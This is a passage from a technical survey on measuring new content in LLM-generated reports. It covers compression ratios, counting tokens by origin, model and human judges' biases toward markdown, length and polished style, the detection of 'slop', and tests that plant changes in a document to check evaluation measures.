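At full length, the articles looked more repetitive than most of the models' summaries. At equal length, all six models had higher ratios than the articles and the journalists' summaries, though GPT-4's was only slightly higher than the articles'. On a second news collection, GPT-4 and one other model scored slightly below the journalists' summaries. Stock opening phrases may explain why Llama-2's ratio rose to 2.96, since cutting a summary keeps only its opening.

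Cutting texts to equal length has two drawbacks. It removes any repetition near the end of a long document, where padding may be worst, and adding a shorter text to the comparison means recalculating every score.

### How compression compares with other measures of diversity

Shaib and colleagues examined which published diversity scores measure different things. Compression ratios correlated strongly or moderately with most scores based on repeated words and n-grams, and they were much faster to calculate than scores that compare every pair of texts. The pairwise scores would take an estimated 48 to 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions.

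They recommend reporting the compression ratio with three other scores, and always giving the length of the texts:

- Self-repetition counts four-word sequences that also occur in other outputs from the same model.
- Self-BLEU averages the overlap in wording between pairs of outputs, using a formula that researchers developed for judging translations.
- The part-of-speech compression ratio replaces each word with its grammatical label before compression, so it detects repeated sentence patterns.

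The part-of-speech ratio showed the most differences between human and model summaries. It could help detect formulaic prose, but two sentences with the same grammar can make different claims. A score based on embeddings was less useful because it hardly changed between groups of texts once their lengths were equalised.

In another comparison, people wrote texts of about 370 words either alone or with a language model. The compression ratio was 2.90 for texts written alone, 2.94 for those written with GPT-3 and 3.06 for those written with a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The difference is small, but text length cannot explain it.

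These scores measure repetition across a collection, not within a single document. The 32 KB window also affects them unevenly, since gzip can compare a 52-word summary with nearly 100 earlier summaries but a 452-word article with only about 11 earlier ones. Shaib and colleagues did not test the scores against human judgments of diversity, which they consider hard to collect for long texts.

### Counting tokens by origin

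A compression ratio measures how much repetition a text contains, but not where the repetition came from. In *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) sorted tokens by origin instead. They studied the output of a system that processed 167,034 published patient descriptions. One language model extracted facts, answered questions and wrote summaries, and another checked the results. The stored text, including the original descriptions, totaled 2.51 billion tokens.

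| Origin | Tokens (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Source text, counted once | 104.2 | 4.2% |
| Generated text, first occurrence | 168.5 | 6.7% |
| Copied source text | 1,695.2 | 67.5% |
| Duplicated generated text | 298.3 | 11.9% |
| Scaffold, such as identifiers and category labels | 244.6 | 9.7% |

They propose two ratios for describing such a collection. The Trainable-Unique Ratio (TUR) is the share of tokens in the first two rows:

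TUR = (104.2 + 168.5) / 2,510.7 = 0.109

The Context-Copy Ratio (CCR) is the share that the system copied from the source:

CCR = 1,695.2 / 2,510.7 = 0.675

10.9% of the collection counts as unique, and 79.4% repeats something else in it. The unique share includes the original patient descriptions, so a better measure of the model's contribution is the 6.7% of tokens in generated text that had not occurred before.

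The system deliberately stored source text beside each extracted fact so that the second model could check it. In one record, the extracted fact made up 0.3% of the characters and copied source text made up 72%. Passages from each patient's description appeared 42.8 times on average, although many were single sentences. Storing each description once and pointing to it would remove this copying without losing information. The generated text was repetitive because the model reused stock wording across patients. The phrase "is significant as it" opened the reasoning in 64,903 items.

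Lazem and Teahan identified copied text mainly by the database field that contained it, then checked 200 records. All 9,031 fields labelled as copied matched the source exactly. Of 2,289 generated fields, 95.9% did not appear word for word in the source, and the rest were short answers that quoted it. A prose report has no such fields, so an evaluator would have to find copied passages by searching for shared word sequences. These proportions come from one system that stores records, so they are not a reason to expect a typical report to be two-thirds copied.

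### The compression and near-duplicate checks

Lazem and Teahan compressed the full collection and each kind of text separately, using four programs. They reported each ratio as compressed size divided by original size, so the table converts their figures.

| Text | gzip | bzip2 | LZMA | PPMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 17 | 19 | 32 | 23 |
| Unique part | 4.4 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 8.5 |
| Copied source text | 29 | 24 | 48 | 27 |
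| Duplicated generated text | 6.3 | 7.8 | 10 | 12 |

The full collection compressed 2.7 to 4.7 times more than its unique part, depending on the program. Compression does not use the labels, so this is good evidence that the sorting separated repeated text from the rest. Reordering the records barely changed the ratios. Even the unique part compressed more than ordinary English usually does, which suggests that it still contained a lot of shared phrasing.

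The main count treats two generated strings as duplicates only if they match exactly. To see how much this missed, Lazem and Teahan applied MinHash to a 2% sample of 76,400 generated strings and looked for pairs with a Jaccard similarity above 0.85. The share counted as unique fell from 57.8% to 56.3%. They conclude that the repetition is mostly verbatim and not paraphrase. The check shows that small edits made little difference, but it could not have found many paraphrases. S1 and S3, for example, have a Jaccard similarity of 0.05, so they would count as different.

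### Unique text can still be restatement

The system also wrote one summary for each patient. These summaries contained 48.3 million tokens, with no copied source fields and almost no duplicated strings (0.0005%). The same models produced them from the same patient descriptions, so Lazem and Teahan argue that the repetition elsewhere came from the system's design and is not inevitable with language models.

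The summaries still compressed by 81%, a ratio of about 5.3, because they used similar phrasing for different patients. Counting tokens by origin does not detect this similarity.

"Unique" here means only that the same string has not already occurred. A summary that paraphrases a patient's description counts as entirely unique, although an accurate summary should add nothing to the description. Summaries make up 29% of the unique generated tokens, so at least that share is restatement, apart from any errors. The true share of new content could therefore be well below 6.7%.

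The clinic report shows the same problem on a small scale. If the evaluator matches whole sentences and leaves the sources out of the total, only S2 counts as copied. The CCR is then 11/62, or 0.18, and the TUR is 51/62, or 0.82. The 51 "unique" words include the paraphrase in S1, the repetition in S3 and the invention in S5. Only the 17 words of S4 contain a synthesis.

### Does repetition make training text less useful?

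Lazem and Teahan also tested whether the repetition mattered to a model trained on the collection. They further trained a medical language model on one of three versions, each 174.3 million words long: the full text, the text without copied source passages, or the text without either kind of repetition. They then tested how well the model helped identify disease names in two hand-labelled sets of research abstracts. The scores combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

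| Training text | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.672 | 0.603 |
| Without copied source text | 0.688 | 0.616 |
| Without either kind of repetition | 0.701 | 0.617 |

Removing repetition helped on both sets, and the overall gain also appeared after two shorter periods of training. The researchers expected rare diseases to benefit most but found no reliable effect on them. The gains are modest and come from one model and one kind of task. They support the view that a model learns less from repeated tokens than from distinct ones. They do not show that the generated text added anything to the patient descriptions, because no version contained the descriptions alone.

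### Human and machine text

A low compression ratio is not necessarily a sign of substance, even if repetition raises the ratio. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, October 2026) compares 200 human and machine texts from a collection whose machine text came mostly from the model Bloomz. The compressed size averaged 0.541 of the original for human text and 0.587 for machine text. These figures convert to compression ratios of 1.85 and 1.70, so the machine text was harder to compress.

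GPT-2 predicted the same machine text more easily than the human text, with a perplexity (a measure based on average surprisal) of 30.2 compared with 40.0. Creanga and Dinu suggest that language models choose likely continuations while using a wider vocabulary than people do. Human writers, for instance, repeated their verbs more often. Exact repetition helps gzip compress text, whereas GPT-2 can also predict a familiar idea in new words.

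Creanga and Dinu compressed each text separately, while Shaib and colleagues joined hundreds of texts, which let gzip exploit phrases that a model reused across summaries. This difference may explain why Shaib and colleagues, unlike Creanga and Dinu, found that models' summaries compressed more than human text. Length may also explain part of the gap that Creanga and Dinu found. Human texts in their wider data averaged 61.6 verbs and machine texts 50.2, so the human texts were probably longer, and the comparison did not adjust for this.

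Neither result shows which texts contained more content. A writer can make a report harder to compress without adding any claims, for example by calling the same waits "delays", "queues" and "time before an appointment".

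## How model and human judges mistake tidy structure for content

Claim counts and compressed file sizes need interpretation, so many evaluators instead ask a model judge which of two texts is better. The verdict is evidence about content only if it stays the same when the layout alone changes, and in many experiments it does not.

### The same answer in markdown and in prose

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five language models as judges on 50 questions about mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered each question in both plain prose and markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. Both versions had the same content, so an unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. Each judge saw the pairs in both orders, which cancels out any preference for the first answer.

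The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no overall preference. For 30 of the pairs, Soumik and a volunteer also chose the answer they would rather read and use.

| Judge | Bias towards markdown, all pairs | Chose markdown, 30 pairs | Chose prose, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% | 10% |
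| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% | 40% |
| Two people | not tested | 57% | 43% |

Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown. By comparison, the order of the answers hardly mattered, with a bias of 0.04 or less for every judge.

The two people's combined figure of 57% is rough. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs, little better than chance, and the margin of error on the combined figure is about 13 points. Even at 70%, though, they would have chosen markdown less often than four of the judges. Llama's 73% understates its preference, because it called nearly all the other pairs ties. When it did choose, it picked markdown in 22 of 23 pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4o picked markdown in 57% of pairs, the same as the two people.

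The preference varied by topic. On factual questions, the closest match to a research report, the scores ranged from +0.40 to +1.00. On creative writing they ranged from −0.45 to +0.40, and GPT-4o clearly preferred prose. Each score is based on only 20 verdicts. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, so they do not show how the newest models behave.

### Longer answers with nothing new

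Soumik also compared short answers, averaging 64 words, with expanded versions, averaging 178 words, that were meant to add no facts. Three of the five judges tended to choose the expanded version. As a check, the judges also compared 25 thorough answers with copies cut to about 40% of their length. All five chose the complete answer in at least 88% of these pairs, so they could tell when content was missing.

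The table shows the judge's bias towards the longer answer under three ways of asking. In the first, the judge gave only a verdict. In the second, it reasoned step by step before giving one. In the third, it reasoned and filled in a scoring guide, and a verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped.

| Judge | Verdict only | Reasoning first | Reasoning and scoring guide |
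|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

The third method looks best on agreement with human preferences. It raised Claude's agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% on a separate set of 400 answer pairs, but it also increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges. Judges use the scoring guide to rate completeness and depth of reasoning, and a padded answer can look stronger on both. This may explain part of the increase but not all of it, because GPT-4o's preference for longer answers appeared once it reasoned step by step, even without the guide.

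Asking the judges to reason first had the opposite effect on layout, lowering the bias towards markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. An evaluator who changes the instructions to fix one bias therefore needs to retest for the other.

In 16 of the 50 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash's "expanded" version was shorter. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, so the figures measure a preference for length, which is not always a preference for padding.

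*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which helped to make model judges popular, contains the best-known test of padding. The researchers lengthened 23 answers that contained a numbered list by repeating the list. Two early judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, each preferred the repetitive version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. All three judges correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical, so they often missed padding even though they could recognise an exact copy.

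Evidence on more recent judges is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured the bias towards longer answers in 21 judge models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and found it below 0.011 in all of them. However, the measure uses a fixed formula for length differences and a single set of instructions, and the paper does not claim that the bias has disappeared in other settings.

Two other studies did find that extra words can sway model judges. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text. Extra words swayed them more than the order of the answers did, and some judges strongly favoured the wordier of two equivalent answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) added redundant but fluent text to one of two answers and asked five openly available models to judge the pairs. Under ordinary instructions, 30% to 55% of the judges' explanations leaned towards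 the padded answer. The most effective of three sets of instructions reduced this to between 15% and 26%.

These results probably differ because the tests differ, and a model that resists one kind of padding may not resist another. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes an easy way to check a particular judge. The evaluator appends repeated sentences to an answer, which makes it longer and strictly worse, and counts how often the judge prefers the padded version. The method needs only the sentence boundaries, so it works in many languages. However, it tests judges on short answers, and DeepResearch-ReportEval found that judges often fail to notice repetition at all in a complete report.

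### Matched pairs and reward models

A preference for tidy layout can also shape what language models write. Developers often train them with a reward model, a program that has learned from people's choices to score answers. If the reward model scores lists higher, the language model learns to write more lists.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models and three general language models used as judges. They looked at length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they needed pairs of answers that differed in that feature and as little else as possible.

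The obvious method is to have a language model add structure to an answer and then compare the result with the original. But rewriting also changes the wording in other ways, and a judge might be reacting to those. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rewrote every answer twice:

1. GPT-4o rewrites the original answer to strengthen the feature, for instance by making it more structured.
2. GPT-4o rewrites that new version to remove the feature.
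3. The judge compares the two rewritten versions, and the original plays no part.

GPT-4o has now processed both versions, so its typical wording should affect them about equally. The team made 100 pairs for each feature and collected three human judgments on each pair.

The models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time. They preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time, while people chose it in 33.7% of pairs. Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed more than half the time.

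In one example, the question was how researchers in language processing have studied programs that ask a user to clarify something. One answer explained a few developments in some technical detail, such as training models on ambiguous conversations. The other looked much like an empty report, with eight labelled points, among them "Data Utilization", "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges", and a broad statement under each. The human majority preferred the first answer, while the model preferred the second. For the questions on vagueness, however, the human judges were the researchers themselves, who knew what the experiment was about.

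The results for length also need some caution, because some of the models' preference for longer answers may have been for content. In the example the researchers print, the short answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version also mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol, so a program that counted atomic claims would find more in it. People saw the same pairs, though, and usually chose the shorter answer.

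### Where the preference comes from, and a partial repair

Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the human preference data used to train the reward models. When only one answer in a pair was structured, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model trained on such data can learn that structure predicts a good score, even when people chose the structured answers for other reasons.

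The reward models tended to reward the features, which people on the whole slightly disliked. In the matched pairs, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

To make the reward model rely less on these features, the researchers created new training examples. They took an answer that people had already rejected, added one of the features, such as jargon or structure, and labelled the result as still worse than the answer people had chosen. The feature was then no longer a reliable sign of quality. After this extra training, the model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

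After the training, disagreement fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness, 17 for jargon and 3 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before the training, the reward models had chosen structured answers as often as people did, and the training made them choose those answers less often than people. With 100 pairs for each feature, only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance variation.

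### Polished proposals with nothing in them

Matched pairs show that a judge responds to style, but not whether it can recognise better content. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both style and substance. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each of 600 research ideas from conference papers. Some versions changed only the style, by adding words, grand visions or confident claims. Others changed the substance. A "hollow" version kept the persuasive presentation but removed the support, a "flawed" version had faulty logic, and an "enriched" version contained extra substance.

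Their benchmark, SciStyleBench, has three measures:

- The Style Bias Index is the average change in score when only the style differs. The published formula includes the score of a plain version twice, but the two cancel out. What remains is the absolute difference between a stylised version's score and a simple paraphrase's score.
- The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs in which the version with more substance gets the higher score.
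- The Adversarial Win Rate is the same share for pairs in which the better idea is in plain language and the weaker one has persuasive packaging.

The table shows average results for four general language models used as judges, each tested with three amounts of background literature. The substance figure in the third row is an average calculated from the published results.

| How the judge worked | Style bias (lower is better) | Recognised more substance | Chose plain and strong over polished and weak |
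|---|---|---|---|
| Scored the text directly | 0.566 | 50.4% | 55.4% |
| Received a reminder to allow for style | 0.581 | 55.1% | 57.1% |
| Received notes on the style from a language model | 0.999 | 56.0% | 85.3% |
| Received notes from a specially trained program | 0.501 | 75.9% | 89.9% |

Judges that scored the text directly gave the better idea a higher score only about half the time. Reminding them about style barely helped. Notes from a program trained to recognise style helped much more, although style bias fell only slightly. Notes from a general language model made judges favour strong ideas written plainly but nearly doubled the style bias, which Ji and colleagues interpret as overcorrection.

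The averages hide large differences between models. With no background literature, the small model Qwen3.5-4B gave the idea with more substance a higher score in 86% of pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 2%. Ties count as failures, so many of Llama's failures may be pairs in which it gave both ideas the same score.

Ties also explain why low style bias can be misleading. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review scientific papers, had a style bias of only 0.078 when given a fixed set of papers from the field, but it scored 0% on both of the other measures. It had apparently given nearly every version the same score, so neither style nor substance affected its ratings. Anyone who reports that a judge has low style bias should therefore also report whether it detects missing content.

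Some of the measured bias may be justified. The judges scored ideas on novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity, and style affected clarity most, by an average of 1.185 points. A long-winded version can be less clear. The 0.702-point effect on feasibility is harder to justify, because describing an experiment confidently does not make it more feasible.

Two people checked a sample of the rewritten ideas and found that about 93% kept their original substance, but this fell to 87.5% for the version with the most hype. (The paper gives the sample size as 320 pairs in one place and 240 in another.) All six judges were openly available models, most of them small, so the leading commercial models might do better.

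Changes in style could also affect which ideas a research group pursues. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas, a change of style altered 4.6% of the top five on average and 15.9% of the top 30.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for signs of such bias in the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. Surface changes, such as a few added phrases or a false claim about who wrote the answer, shifted those numbers in consistent directions. When the researchers pushed the numbers back, the judge's scores moved back towards their original level. A simple program could use the numbers to predict when a surface change would lower a score. It reached 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, compared with about 0.63 for a program that used only the text. Such a program could warn evaluators of unreliable verdicts, but only if they can access the model's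 internal workings. The result combines seven kinds of surface change, so it doesn't show how well the warning would work for padding alone.

### How far people share the preference

People also prefer structure, but how strongly varies between experiments. The two people in Soumik's test chose markdown 57% of the time. In the data Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, people had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time. In the matched pairs, people chose it about as often as the reward models did, which implies a rate of around 90%.

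The middle figure comes from ordinary answers, where the structured ones may also have been more informative or accurate. The matched pairs largely rule out that explanation, so the preference there is probably for structure itself. It is less clear why Soumik's two readers cared so little about structure. They may be unusual, or the plain answers may have been short enough to read comfortably without headings.

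Of the five features, structure showed the least disagreement between the reward models and people, at 12.6%. So when a model judge favours a report with neat headings, part of the bias probably comes from the people whose choices it was trained on. Asking a few people to confirm the judge's verdict would not correct that part, because they could make the same mistake.

The people in both studies may not have been mistaken, though. They were asked which answer they preferred, not which contained more, and someone can reasonably prefer an answer that is easier to scan.

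The pattern was different for length. In the matched pairs, people usually rejected the longer answer, while models tended to choose it. The raters in the study by Chen and colleagues tended to favour longer contributions, but a longer contribution to a live discussion is not necessarily padded. Padding is easy to see in two short answers side by side but much harder to see in a forty-page report, where a reader has to remember the earlier sections. Rakovic found a weak link between essay marks and knowledge transforming, which may be a sign that markers of longer texts also have trouble spotting padding.

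### Expert readers and "slop"

People have started to use the word "slop" for generic, low-quality text that seems to come from a language model. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, examined what the word means and whether readers agree about it. They first asked 19 people who work in writing, journalism, linguistics, philosophy or language processing for a definition. Nine mentioned irrelevant content, seven repetition, seven factual errors, and five low information density. The researchers turned the answers into a guide with seven codes: density, relevance, factuality, bias, structure, coherence and tone.

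After a trial round and long discussions about how to apply the guide, three professional copy-editors each read 71 news articles and 41 short answers to search queries. They first decided whether each text was slop as a whole, then marked every passage that had one of the seven problems. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers, so that the researchers could compare their judgments.

The comparison uses Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less than that. It tends to be low when a label is rare. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to rare labels.

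| Judgment | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| The text is slop overall | −0.12 to 0.11 | 0.07 to 0.21 |
| Low information density | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Factual problems | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Irrelevant content | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Structure (repetition and stock patterns) | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The editors barely agreed on which texts were slop. Their agreement on low information density was much higher by AC1 (0.55), but only slightly higher by kappa. AC1 can be high largely because everyone agrees that the problem is absent from many texts, so this score does not show that the editors reliably identified the same thin passages. Agreement on structure, which includes repetition, was poor by both statistics. An evaluator who wants people to find repetition should therefore give them a more definite task, such as deciding whether one paragraph contains everything in another.

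The specific codes were still useful. The more passages an editor marked in a text, the more likely the text was to be called slop (correlation 0.63). Irrelevance, low density and poor tone were the strongest predictors overall, but factual errors and poor structure were the strongest in the short answers. So readers seem to apply the word "slop" differently to different kinds of text.

### Can a model recognise slop?

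Shaib and colleagues gave the same guide to three language models. GPT-5's labels had a kappa of 0.01 with the editors'. The editors called 34% of the texts slop, while GPT-5 called only 8% slop, o3-mini 7% and DeepSeek-V3 3%. When GPT-5 did call a text slop, the editors agreed 38% of the time, hardly better than the 34% expected from random labelling.

This does not show that GPT-5 was worse than a human reader at recognising slop, because two of the editors also had a kappa of 0.01 with each other, and no model can match all the experts when they disagree on a label. The clearer difference is that the models were much more lenient, so a developer who relied on GPT-5 to screen reports would have passed nearly all of them.

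Asking GPT-5 about one code at a time seemed to work better. It marked at least one passage in 80% of the news articles, and the editors did so in 82%. The editors had also marked 81% of the articles it marked (its precision), and it marked 83% of the articles they had marked (its recall). A program that marked 80% of the articles at random would be expected to score 82% and 80%, so these figures are no evidence for Shaib and colleagues' conclusion that the model largely agreed with people about which articles had problems.

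GPT-5 also marked mostly different passages from the ones the editors marked. Averaged over the seven codes, 16% of the text it marked overlapped with text the editors had marked for the same problem, and it found 3% of the editors' text. It did best on low density, where the figures were 26% and 8%.

Simpler programs did not solve the problem either. The researchers tested statistics on vocabulary and sentence structure, along with standard measures of qualities such as density and repetition. Sentence structure alone worked best, scoring 0.64 and 0.68 with two types of program, where 0.5 is guessing. Grammar may therefore be a better clue than the standard density measures to whether a text feels like slop, but it does not measure what the text adds.

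### When a preference for structure is reasonable

Headings help readers find a topic, and a table can reveal that a figure is missing for one year. Soumik suggests that judges may prefer markdown for technical answers because it makes them easier to read, which would fit the weaker preference for it in creative writing. A score for presentation should reward these benefits, but the preference should not be treated as evidence that the structured text contains more.

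The clinic example can be adapted to test whether a judge makes that mistake. The first version of the report is a plain paragraph with S1, S2 and S4. The second has S1, S2 and S3 under the headings "Waiting times", "Patient demand" and "Key takeaway", respectively.

| Version | Words | Distinct supported claims | Contains the synthesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paragraph: S1, S2, S4 | 42 | 3 | Yes |
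| Three headings: S1, S2, S3 | 42 | 2 | No |

Both versions have 42 words, so a preference for length cannot affect the choice. A judge can reasonably choose the version with headings when asked which is easier to scan, but should choose the plain paragraph when asked which has more information about the clinic. The "key takeaway" in the version with headings only repeats that waits became ten minutes shorter. Asking both questions, with the order of the versions reversed half the time, shows whether the judge can distinguish layout from content. One pair is weak evidence, but an evaluator could make fifty from real reports.

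*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a stricter test based on the same idea. Wrong answers are professionally formatted, with typeset equations, step headings and labels, while correct answers are in plain text. A judge that chooses the formatted answer is wrong, however readable it is.

Soumik recommends putting both texts into the same format before a model judges them, which removes the advantage of neat layout. However, the evaluator should turn headings that make claims into sentences instead of deleting them. Tables also need care, because a comparison that is obvious in a grid may be hard to follow in a paragraph.

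The format matters less if the judge never sees the whole report, for example when it checks one atomic claim at a time against the sources. Headings and bullet points then can't influence the verdict, although the judge could still get the reasoning wrong.

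## Checking the measures and reporting the result

Before relying on a measure, an evaluator can test it by changing one thing in a document whose content they already know and checking whether the score changes as it should. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) made such tests systematic, with 34 templates that each damage one quality of a text, such as its fluency, by dropping small words for example. *AutoMetrics* (2025) defines sensitivity as the score falling when the text gets worse, and stability as the score holding steady when the text changes but its quality does not.

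### Four planted changes

Evaluators can test a measure of new content by making four copies of a document and adding only one kind of material to each: headings, a paraphrase of an existing passage, a new supported inference, or an invented claim. A sound measure should rise for the inference and stay level for the other three.

The clinic report already contains most of the parts needed. S1 and S2 can serve as the original document, and the addition can be the headings "Waiting times" and "Patient demand", the paraphrase S3, the synthesis S4 or the invention S5. The claim counts below assume that the entailment model gets the arithmetic right.

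| Measure | S1 and S2 | With headings | With S3 | With S4 | With S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel words | 8% | 14% | 19% | 38% | 24% |
| Distinct claims | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Distinct supported claims | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Distinct supported claims per 100 words | 8.0 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Supported syntheses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The share of novel words rises in all four tests, even for the headings. Counting distinct claims handles the headings and the paraphrase correctly, but it counts the invention the same as the inference until the evaluator checks support. The counts of distinct supported claims and of supported syntheses pass all four tests. Claims per 100 words falls in every column, including the one where it should rise, because S4 makes one new claim in 17 words and the original document averaged more than one claim per 17 words.

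It is also worth making a fifth copy that adds a fact copied from a source the document has not yet used. If the document starts as S1 alone, adding S2 raises the number of distinct supported claims from one to two but leaves the number of syntheses at zero. Therefore, only the synthesis count measures what the document adds beyond its sources.

Most of the other measures should fail at least one test. Total surprisal and gzip-compressed size increase for all four changes, since any extra text takes some bits to encode. An embedding threshold low enough to classify S3 as restatement may also classify S4 as restatement. Factual precision starts at 100% here, so it cannot rise, and it falls only for the invention. In a document that already contains an error, repetition would raise it, as the CORE experiments showed. A model judge asked for an overall preference may well favour the headings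 and the padding, given its known biases.

Tests on medical reports show that a similarity score can be poor at detecting errors. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) altered reports on spine scans and measured the effect on BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word using embeddings. Superficial structural changes lowered the score by 11.5%, while reversing a negation lowered it by 6.6%, the same as a paraphrase. *CTest-Metric* (2026) planted errors in reports on CT scans, and BERTScore fell by only about 0.02 even with several errors. The GREEN score fell by 0.08 at the mildest level of error and by 0.61 at the most severe. It makes sense to test measures with changes of several sizes, because two measures that respond similarly to a small change can differ widely after a large one.

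*Super Research* (2026) ran a similar test on 120 full research reports, removing or adding one to three key facts or insights. Scores from a measure that compares each report with a prepared graph of expected content moved in the right direction in 57.4% to 79.6% of cases. Scores from an ordinary model judge did so in 14.8% to 22.2%. The judge used a scale of 1 to 10, so many of its scores may have stayed the same. A mark out of ten is a poor way to detect one missing conclusion in a forty-page report.

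The planted changes themselves also need checking. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), researchers inserted errors into scientific papers and audited 40 of the changes by hand. They judged 33 to be real errors, two not to be errors at all and five ambiguous. Even a perfect detector would have appeared to miss some errors, because it would not have flagged changes that weren't errors. Measures that someone else has validated need checking too. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that no single factuality measure has yet proved robust across tasks and domains.

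### Planted changes in ReportLogic

In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) tested model judges by planting changes in research reports. Their benchmark measures logical quality, meaning how well a reader can trace, understand and verify the argument, rather than how much a report adds. But two of their changes match the tests above almost exactly. One lengthens a report with paraphrase that adds no new information, and the other adds light headings, numbering, signposts and short transitions around the same claims.

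Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote altered versions of the reports for 300 sampled cases. Two annotators kept a version only if they agreed that the change affected only the intended feature, left the rest of the text nearly intact, and was noticeable without being absurd. Each judge then compared the original report with the altered one.

Of the changes that left the logic intact, added length won judges over most consistently. Added structure and relabelling existing statements as "evidence" also had an effect, while stronger hedging had the least effect. A tie counted as resisting the change, which is fair because two logically equal reports should tie.

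Zhao and colleagues also planted real defects, such as deleting the reasoning that connects evidence to a conclusion. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, often failed to penalise missing links and breaks between neighbouring passages. When it did penalise a defect, it usually confined the penalty to the right part of the scoring guide. Their explanation for the failures, which is plausible but unproven, is that o3 reconstructs the missing step and then accepts the repaired argument. Suppose the clinic report had contained only "Waits fell, so lower demand cannot be the reason." A judge that has read Source B could supply the rise in visits without noticing that it was missing from the report.

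The team's own trained judge agreed with human experts in 73% to 75% of comparisons across three sets of questions, slightly more often than any of the 16 general models. Extra length still affected its judgments, so even a judge that agrees closely with people needs to be tested on padded text.

### Specific and lenient rubrics

A rubric, or scoring guide, can make human judgments much more consistent. Zhao and colleagues asked three trained experts to compare pairs of reports and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

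| Guidance | Fleiss' kappa | Average agreement between two experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 70.1% |
| Fixed definitions of eight logical qualities | 0.67 | 78.7% |
| Questions written for the particular pair of reports | 0.71 | 81.7% |

Most of the gain came from having any rubric at all. The specific version gave the experts a question for each quality, a good and a bad example, and pointers to the passages to inspect. Even so, kappa reached only 0.42 on internal consistency, perhaps because two contradictory statements can be many pages apart.

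Model judges also matched the human verdicts more often with the specific rubric than with the general rubric or no rubric. Part of that improvement may be circular, because people had used the same kind of rubric to reach those verdicts. For new content, a specific question might be "Does the third sentence say anything about waiting times that the first does not?" Two readers are more likely to agree on that than on whether the clinic report is repetitive.

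The relevance rubric in *CogGen* is far more lenient. Under it, the judge should penalise only content that is off topic or "excessively repetitive", which is defined as the same points repeated verbatim multiple times. S3 would not be penalised, because it occurs once and shares few words with S1. The rubric is not entirely consistent, since its description of a middling report mentions noticeable repetition across sections. The leniency is meant to keep background and methodology sections from being marked down as unnecessary, but it also makes a high relevance score very weak evidence that a report is free of padding.

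*CogGen* also includes what amounts to an accidental invented-claim test. With short search snippets in place of summaries of full web pages, the share of claims that people could support from the web fell from 76.3% to 50.0%. The average quality score barely changed (0.4992 to 0.5019), so the damage was discovered only because support was measured separately.

### A working procedure

The measures work best in sequence, with the less demanding ones first to reduce the work needed for the rest. The workloads below are for the earlier example of a 200-sentence report with 20,000 source sentences.

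| Step | Cost | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the source set | Little if the system logs every page, possibly hours if not | A missing source makes copied text look new |
| 2. Strip scaffold | One quick pass by a program or model | Deleting headings that make claims |
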